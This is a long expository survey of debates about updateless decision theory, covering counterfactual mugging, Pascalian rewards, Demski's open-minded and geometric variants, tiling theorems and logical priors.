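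In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai allows that someone who cares about total welfare may reject the trade. He suggests that such a person look for ways to influence richer universes directly. Some of these may be simulating ours, in which case our descendants might escape or the simulators might release them out of altruism. Beings in a richer universe might also base their actions on predictions of what we do. Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, but he notes that he isn't recommending anything like paying the mugger. He wants our civilization to become better at philosophy, partly by building AI that can correct our philosophical mistakes, so that we can work out later whether such plans make sense.

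A commenter doubted that other universes should count for orders of magnitude more than ours. If half of a person's moral parliament cares overwhelmingly about infinite universes and the other half cares about all universes, the sensible plan is probably still to prevent astronomical waste in our universe, since one can later trade the resources or use them to explore Dai's ideas. Dai estimated that over 80% of his own delegates who care about astronomical waste would value a universe with 10^(10^120) operations at least 100 times as much as one with 10^120. The commenter put the figure at 50% or 60%.

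### Does a universe's value grow with its size?

The high ticket price and Tom's side of the trade both depend on the assumption that a universe matters roughly in proportion to what it could contain. Christiano doubts this. In his discussion with Soares, he said he tentatively thinks value is almost independent of size among reasonably large universes. Given equally simple universes of 10^20 and 10^30 people, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or 1.000001 times as much, but he finds it implausible that he cares 10^10 times as much. Within any one universe, though, he thinks twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good.

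This changes both cases. If the agent cares equally about the two universes as wholes, it pays at most 50 cents for the ticket when the theories are equally likely, and at most a billionth of a dollar when the theory with the larger universe has a probability of 10^-9. Even if it cares twice as much about the larger universe, it pays at most 67 cents at even odds. Tom needed a dollar to be worth ten times as much in the vast universe. If money buys a similar share of the future in either universe, caring twice as much about the vast one isn't enough, and he turns Eve down.

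Christiano offers an argument to make the view more sympathetic, though he says it isn't why he holds it. A universe made of 10^10 copies of the 10^20-person universe, or even 3^^^3 copies, is hardly more complex than the original. Someone who cares in proportion to the number of people should therefore already be ignoring both universes in his example in favor of these larger ones, and there is always a bigger one for little extra complexity. He thinks a person who insists that for every universe there is a bigger one that matters far more may have inconsistent preferences, and he thinks this pessimistic view is about 50% likely to be right.

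As with the weights on individual lives, the drawback is that a life counts for less in a bigger universe. Suppose the two universes are equally likely, and a policy would save one life in the smaller and end a billion lives in the larger. If the universes matter equally, each life in the larger has a ten-billionth of the weight of a life in the smaller, so the billion deaths count as a tenth of a life and the policy is good. Soares found it counterintuitive to care less about each life in a bigger universe. He also had conflicting intuitions about whether running a second identical copy of some happy people is nearly useless or nearly twice as good. Christiano isn't much drawn to counting only distinct experiences, which he thinks has some crazy consequences of its own.

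The view also can't extend to universes of every size. A hypothesis with a probability of 10^-9 might imply that only 1,000 people exist. If that universe mattered as much as one with 10^20 people, each of its inhabitants would count 10^17 times as much as an inhabitant of the larger one. Even after allowing for the low probability, a benefit to one of them would outweigh the same benefit to nearly a hundred million people in the larger universe. Christiano's restriction to reasonably large universes excludes this case, but he still needs another rule for small ones.

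## Should the agent stop caring about worlds its evidence rules out?

On Christiano's view, an agent cares less about vast universes, but a universe it has ruled out still counts as much as any other. Updating would remove that universe from consideration entirely. But an agent that always updates also refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so several people have looked for a way to update on some things and not others.

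### The argument from self-modification

LessWrong introduces UDT as a remedy for *dynamic inconsistency*, having desires that conflict over time. Someone might think $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks, but much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. After a year, their preference will have changed even if they have learned nothing new.

An updateful agent that expects to meet Omega has a similar conflict, since before the toss it favors a policy of paying, but after seeing tails it prefers not to pay. The policy is worth $4,950 on average, so before the toss the agent should be willing to spend up to that much on a device that would make it pay. An agent that can edit its own program can instead rewrite itself so that it will pay, and it has a reason to do the same for every future mugging it might face. A UDT agent needs neither the device nor the rewrite because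 it already does what it would have committed to.

This argument supports a more limited kind of updatelessness than UDT with a broad prior. An agent that rewrites itself uses its beliefs at that moment, so it gives no weight to worlds it has already ruled out. If it knows how a coin landed, it gains nothing by committing to sacrifice something for the sake of the other outcome. Its commitments cover only what it has yet to learn. However, worlds it rules out after the rewrite keep their influence, so a large enough reward in one of them could still determine what it does.

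Some critics accept that an agent should commit itself in advance, but deny that it should pay in Nesov's case, where it had no warning and made no commitment. Refusing would have lost the agent money if the coin had landed heads, but the agent knows that it didn't. One critic argued that UDT violates Yudkowsky's principle that rational agents should win, since the agent that keeps its $100 seems to be winning. The same critic described an agent that has to give up a hand now because this would have saved its life had the coin landed the other way. The fact that the agent would have agreed to this yesterday then seems a weak reason to do it.

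The usual reply is that one should judge a decision theory from the position of someone choosing which theory to adopt before knowing how the coins will land. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of paying from now on, but it doesn't quite apply to an agent that has already seen tails and never adopted the policy. UDT has that agent act as if it had chosen beforehand, and a critic can reject this step without making a mistake about probability.

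### Caring less about ruled-out worlds

An agent might also care less about the worlds its evidence rules out without ceasing to care entirely. One can describe updating as ceasing to care about worlds in which one doesn't exist as an observer, rather than as discovering that those worlds are impossible. Dai asked why the concern has to be all or nothing. He imagined a counterfactual mugging in which Omega pays $101 on heads instead of $10,000. A fully updateless agent pays the $100 on tails because a policy of paying gains 50 cents on average, but an agent that cares a little less about the heads world refuses.

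Suppose the agent multiplies the weight of every ruled-out world by d. It pays for the usual $10,000 offer if d is above 1%, but for a $101 offer only if d is above 100/101, or about 99%. An agent that counts ruled-out worlds at half their weight accepts the very good bargains and turns down the marginal ones. Many people would find that policy sensible.

A fixed discount gives little protection against enormous rewards, though, because it only multiplies the reward the agent requires by 1/d. The agent that would pay a stranger for a $50 trillion reward in a ruled-out world now needs $100 trillion if that world gets half weight, or $5 quadrillion if it gets one percent. If utility is unbounded, the stranger can promise these amounts as easily as the original one.

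Dai also suggested dividing the utility function in two, so that the agent's concern for itself changes with its observations but its concern for others doesn't. This agent would refuse to pay Omega if it wanted the $10,000 for itself, but would pay if the money would have gone to famine relief. A being in a ruled-out world could still influence the agent by offering to help other people there.

### Omega comes back every week

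In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski argues for a middle position using a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns and asks again, explaining that it is using the same coin toss. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay on tails.

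The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so if paying was a good policy in the first week, it is a good policy in every later week. Demski assumes the agent values each dollar equally but discounts the future. If money next week is worth 99.9% as much as money today, paying forever is worth $4,950 / 0.001 = $4.95 million in advance, so a UDT agent never stops paying. Demski suspects most people would feel foolish by the hundredth week for having spent $10,000 to benefit a world that never existed.

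Some commenters disagreed. One added up such payments over 50 years and thought the bet looked good. Another saw no difference between this and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski later agreed that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition and that his other example was more convincing.

### Lizard World

Demski's other example concerns the lizards who reward agents for updating. Suppose the agent's prior gives weight one half to being born in Lizard World and one half to being born on Earth, where it will meet Omega once. The lizards reward the agent if its policy is the one an updateful agent would follow.

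Paying Omega on tails is worth $4,950 in advance to an agent on Earth. Write l for the prior weight of Lizard World and L for the lizards' reward. The agent refuses to pay Omega when

l × L > (1 − l) × $4,950.

If Lizard World has a weight of one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough. At a weight of one in a million, the lizards have to offer about $4.95 billion. The agent can see that it is on Earth, but this changes neither number.

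These thresholds assume that an agent on Earth is certain to meet Omega. If the chance of meeting Omega is only one in a million, a reward of $4,950 is again enough for lizards with a weight of one in a million to change the agent's answer. Strange worlds therefore change a UDT agent's answer most easily in unusual problems like the counterfactual mugging.

The lizards don't interfere much with ordinary life, since UDT and updateful theories usually recommend the same actions. Other imaginary beings might ask for something worse. But the example shows that a UDT agent can fail at the problem people use to argue for UDT, and that nothing it learns on Earth will correct this. An updateful agent ignores the lizards as soon as it sees where it is. The apple-hating God is a separate difficulty that misleads both kinds of agent.

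### Two conditions for learning

Demski thinks a sensible agent should eventually face facts, even if it doesn't do so immediately. Write P0 for its prior, and Pn for what the prior would become if the agent updated on everything it had observed by time n. He defines two conditions:

- *Eventual Learning*: at time t, the agent follows UDT with Pf(t) as its prior, where f(t) may lag behind t but keeps growing without limit.
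- *Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is some time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones UDT would make with Pn as its prior.

For example, suppose that in week t an agent treats as settled only what it had learned by week t/2, so f(t) = t/2. In week 52 it learns that Omega's coin landed tails. It keeps paying until week 104, when it counts the toss as settled and stops. By then it has lost $5,200, but it would have received $520,000 over the same period if the coin had landed heads. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the latest toss is always too recent to count as settled, so the agent can keep paying.

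The same agent also stops obeying the lizards, because it eventually takes for granted that it lives on Earth. This approach can solve a counterfactual mugging, because the agent takes its general situation for granted but not yet the latest coin toss. It works only if the agent learned about Omega well before it saw the coin. In Nesov's story it didn't, so it has to use older beliefs, in which Omega was very unlikely and rivals such as Nomega may have been just as likely. Demski therefore claims only that an agent will come to understand problems similar to ones it has faced often enough.

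Learning-UDT is much stricter because it includes the case where n is zero, so the agent's decisions must eventually agree with its original prior as well as with all the updated ones. No agent can satisfy this if Omega might return every week with the same coin. The agent should pay forever according to its original prior, but refuse forever according to any prior updated on the toss. Learning-UDT is therefore partly a condition on the prior, which must exclude endless links of this kind.

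Neither condition limits how long the agent can take to learn. An agent with no lag satisfies Eventual Learning, although it is completely updateful. So does an agent with a lag of a thousand years, which might first ruin itself for the sake of a world that its evidence ruled out on the first day. Learning eventually may be good enough if mistakes are reversible and accumulate slowly, as with $100 a week. It helps much less when a single decision is catastrophic, and Pascalian rewards are large enough to justify such decisions.

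### Limiting the links between worlds

One could keep UDT, rather than making the agent update, and choose a prior that limits how much the agent's actions here can affect other worlds. For instance, the prior might allow Omega to use the same toss for a year, but not forever. Demski compares this to the *no-traps assumption* in learning theory. An agent can't explore safely if any unfamiliar action might kill it, so theorists often assume that no mistake is permanent, even though real environments contain deadly traps. An agent that might be linked to another world forever has a similar problem, so one could assume that all such links end.

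He also suspects that limited agents would satisfy this assumption automatically. Paying Omega makes sense only if the agent believes that Omega's simulation matches its own choice, and an agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. A commenter similarly suggested that the agent should use its computing power on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyze than Lizard World. This sounds reasonable as practical advice, but a Pascalian world needs only one link with a large enough reward, so limiting the number or duration of links doesn't solve the problem unless the agent also limits how much each link can be worth.

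Demski imagines an opponent who rejects both remedies. If the agent eventually updates, it is dynamically inconsistent, and its earlier self will want to modify it so that it never updates. In the weekly mugging, the earlier self loses an average of $4,950 for each week after the agent stops paying. If the agent instead adopts a prior that excludes such links, someone has to explain why reality excludes them too. Otherwise, the opponent says, "you're simply advising people to be delusional."

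### Would UDT preserve itself?

Demski conceded, at least for the time being, that reality doesn't exclude endless muggings or worlds like the lizards'. He answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that nobody had proved that UDT does any better. The opponent assumes that a UDT agent would never want to change how it makes decisions, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem proving this. He thought an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself, since if he could see that UDT has trouble learning, the agent could too.

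The following year, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some theorems of this kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025). In their terms, an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They are interested in tiling partly because an AI system that can edit itself might otherwise remove its own safeguards.

They show that a UDT 1.1 agent, which chooses a whole policy at once, never has a positive reason to modify itself if the world is *fair*, meaning that a policy's value depends only on how the agent visibly behaves. Suppose one policy has the agent rewrite its program so that it will pay Omega, and another has it pretend to rewrite the program and then pay anyway. The two policies look the same from outside, so they have the same value.

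Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation never has to trust a later self. So they also consider UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time. They prove a similar theorem for it, but they have to assume that different choices don't interfere with each other, that each modification changes only one response, and that the agent can accurately estimate how good its future choices will be. They compare the last assumption to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before finding it.

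These theorems weaken Demski's earlier answer. In a fair world, a UDT 1.1 agent that thinks the weekly mugging is possible has no reason to turn itself into one that stops paying. If it does modify itself, it must be because its computing power is limited or its payoff depends on something besides its behavior. A commenter had already suggested one way this could happen. A person deciding how to program an AI may reason as other people do, while the AI making the same decision a thousand years later reasons like other superintelligences. The two choices would then be correlated with different things, even if they prescribed the same action. Demski thought that any such theorem would have to assume that this doesn't happen.

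However, an agent can want to preserve its decision theory and still have a terrible prior. The theorems show that the agent will be satisfied with its policy by its own standards, but UDT's critics were objecting to those standards.

### Which prior should the agent keep?

The imagined opponent says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski replies by asking what prior we should give an AI, supposing we knew exactly what people value and how to build a working UDT agent. With a prior as broad as Solomonoff's, the AI would make sacrifices for worlds that we don't believe in. If its prior included too many facts, it would turn down bargains like Omega's that we might want it to accept. The opponent suggests using our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is.

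Suppose we have narrowed the choice of prior to two candidates, and the AI will be able to find out which one represents our beliefs. The wrong candidate may be so bad that an AI giving each a weight of one half would cause a catastrophe. We would then want the AI to update on which candidate is right. Demski argues that people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to use. We should therefore update on that question, even if we remain updateless about coin flips.

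A commenter objected that ordinary UDT already handles such cases. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100 and the other causes a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent does the calculation if it has time, and otherwise leaves both envelopes alone. The objection is correct when a hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, but Demski's worry is about nosy neighbors, such as the values that favored rainbows even in the puppy world.

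### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski took the idea of revising the prior from *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. That paper addresses a different failure, in which an agent commits to a plan before it has thought of some important possibility. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what weight the possibility should have had in its prior, then follows the policy it should have chosen with that prior.

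The game of Chicken illustrates this. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can either swerve or dare the other to swerve by driving straight. Alice's opponent can predict what she will do, and Alice sees the opponent's move before making her own. If she would dare whatever her opponent does, a sane predictor swerves and she scores 0. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, it dares and she scores −1. If they crash, she scores −10. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever her opponent does.

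The predictor dares anyway, and it now occurs to Alice that the predictor might be crazy and dare no matter what she does. She thinks she should have given this possibility some prior probability p. Always daring had an expected value of −10p, and swerving if the predictor dares had an expected value of −1, so she swerves if p is above one in ten. She would swerve if p were one half, but dare and crash if it were one in twenty. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because she can see that the predictor has dared.

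Open-mindedness can make an agent exploitable. A sane predictor that foresees Alice's change of mind can dare on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer that it follow the policy.

Their proposal leaves open how the agent should set its revised prior. Economists and philosophers have studied a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility keeps the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged. Schipper (2025) suggests an extension for an agent that isn't fully confident in its prior. The agent has several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each. When it becomes aware of something new, it revises all of these and uses the prior in which it now has most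 confidence, which may not be the one it used before.

In Pascalian cases, revising the prior can help or hurt. An agent might conclude on reflection that Lizard World never deserved a weight as high as one in a million. But a mugger might describe magical powers that the agent had never thought of, and if the agent's rule gives those powers any positive weight, a large enough promise will still determine its choice. Open-mindedness allows the agent to revise its prior, but the agent still needs a good rule for setting the new one.

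### Bargaining between hypotheses

In 2024, Demski also described an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a LessWrong user called Diffractor, which is to treat the agent's hypotheses as parties who bargain over its policy. UDT instead adds up the expected utilities of all the possible worlds, so one world with enormous stakes can outweigh the rest. In the *Nash bargaining solution*, the standard mathematical model of bargaining, each party has a fallback that it gets if negotiations fail, and the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

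In Demski's example, the agent starts with $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times, using the same coin toss each time. The heads and tails branches bargain, and each has a fallback of $0.

| Times the agent pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
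| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT maximizes the average and pays all five times. An agent that maximizes the product pays twice, which gets it some of the benefit and still leaves the tails branch with some money. This result depends heavily on what each branch gets if negotiations fail. If each could keep its $500, the tails branch would lose from any agreement, so it would never accept one. Demski admits that a branch that Omega asks for money gets nothing in return, and he hopes that both branches could be part of some larger bargain.

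His later post *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite proposal. It treats the hypotheses as parties bargaining over the whole policy, with whatever an updateful agent would do as their fallback. The agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. In another version, more probable hypotheses have more influence.

Demski applies it to the agent that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are worth having, when each set of values covers both worlds:

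| Policy | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever turns out to matter | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT agent always makes rainbows. In Geometric UDT, the fallback is the bottom row, where the agent makes whatever turns out to matter. The agent keeps to this policy because any policy that makes more rainbows is worse under the puppy hypothesis. It departs from the fallback only when another policy is better under both hypotheses. For example, if puppies were much easier to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows in the puppy world, the agent could make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world.

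This also removes the advantage of naming enormous numbers. Multiplying every payoff under one hypothesis by a million, or by 3^^^3, multiplies every product by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. For example, a stranger might ask for $100 when somebody in a ruled-out world would reward payment. If the ordinary worlds and the ruled-out world are treated as separate hypotheses in the bargain, paying leaves the ordinary worlds $100 below their fallback, so the agent keeps its money however large the reward is.

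In Lizard World, the lizards reward updateful behavior, which is also the fallback, so the lizard hypothesis gets its full reward without a deal. Paying Omega would forfeit that reward, and this loss can block the deal even if the hypothesis has a weight of one in a trillion and the reward is a dollar. Without the lizards, the agent's answer depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, the agent pays because paying gains it $4,950 on average. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses because paying is a loss under tails.

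Demski acknowledges a related weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no change can benefit both. Any agreement that leaves them at their fallback gives them a gain of zero, which makes the whole product zero however much the other hypotheses would gain. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no hypothesis can improve on its fallback. He suggests relying on a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the right human values. A commenter also noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below its fallback.

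Another commenter questioned whether the agent should bargain at all. If both worlds matter equally under both hypotheses, making rainbows everywhere has the highest expected value, so the agent should do that. Demski replied that this would be right if the even odds expressed what people care about. If they express uncertainty about what we truly value, we know that Geometric UDT does at least as well by our true values as an updateful AI, whichever values those are, while always making rainbows might be a catastrophe that we could have avoided. They disagree about whether to maximize expected value or accept less of it in return for a guarantee.

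### Which updates are safe?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on a version of UDT for uncertainty about logic, doubts that there is a general rule for when to update. An agent that updates loses the strategic benefits of commitment, but an agent that never updates may keep a bad prior forever. Updating only about which prior is correct doesn't solve the problem, because somebody might punish that update too. He thinks researchers should study which commitments are dangerous for people and AI systems in a world like ours.

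Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes the agent for updating on which beliefs it endorses, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly if someone does. He also thinks an agent that faces many similar problems can get some of both benefits by paying some of the time. Soto agrees but says this doesn't remove the conflict, because in each case the agent either updates or doesn't.

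The *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page on LessWrong describes the shared aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Any way of doing this will fail in some possible world, so one has to argue that the worlds where it fails matter less than the ones where it helps, which is another judgment about the prior.

### Digits of pi

An agent can also be uncertain about mathematics. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is even and paying $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might give each case a probability of one half. If it later proves that the digit is even, should it still pay?

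*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the agent should keep caring about these worlds. In its example, an AI must write a program to face Omega in its place. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI has to decide only whether the program will pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the AI writes a program that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even. An agent that wants to make the same decision as the program must keep a fixed *logical prior* and go on caring about a world in which the digit is odd, although no such world is possible. Once the program has the proof, paying for this reason may seem like paying because 2 + 2 might not have been 4.

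One commenter objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do after correctly verifying that it is even, which can't happen. Another suggested that Omega could compare proof lengths and assume that the agent pays if "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than the opposite.

A logical prior makes the Pascalian problem worse. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent with limited computing power may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, because it hasn't had time to think. If it never updates on its calculations, the weight it first gave to a false theorem could affect its decisions forever, provided that enough was at stake if the theorem were true. The agent could then give up $100 because of an early mathematical mistake, which would be a strange reason to do so.

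Their version of the counterfactual mugging with evidence suggests a way to limit this. Omega's coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. Omega asks for $10 on tails, and pays $100 on heads if the agent would have paid on tails. If Omega's prediction assumes the same practice tosses the agent saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if tails has a probability below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. UDT therefore already recommends acting on information that the predictor assumes.

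*Doubts about Updatelessness* makes the same point with a simpler example. Omega will use a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, taking $1 if it is 0 and paying $2 if it is 1. The agent can first look at another bit, which matches Omega's three times out of four. Paying regardless is worth 50 cents. Paying only if the other bit is 1 is worth

1/2 × (3/4 × $2 − 1/4 × $1) = 62.5 cents.

The agent does better by looking, as long as Omega's prediction doesn't change the other bit. It should therefore learn everything that Omega holds fixed and be updateless only about the rest.

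The post also argues that there is no clear way to hold most of mathematics fixed while changing one digit of pi. Many other calculations depend on that digit, so Omega has to choose which of them to change in its simulation. If one agent calculates the digit by a method that Omega alters, and another by a method that it overlooks, Omega will predict that they behave differently in the impossible case, even if they behave alike in reality. This rewards agents for how they think, which breaks the fairness assumption. On this view, paying over a digit of pi has more to do with influencing Omega's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

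Someone who accepts this could treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would rely on a fixed prior for physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would eventually stop paying Omega over the same digit of pi, because it would have learned the digit. Under this change alone, Lizard World would keep its original weight, because it is a physical possibility. The commenter thinks a formal version of the view implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.
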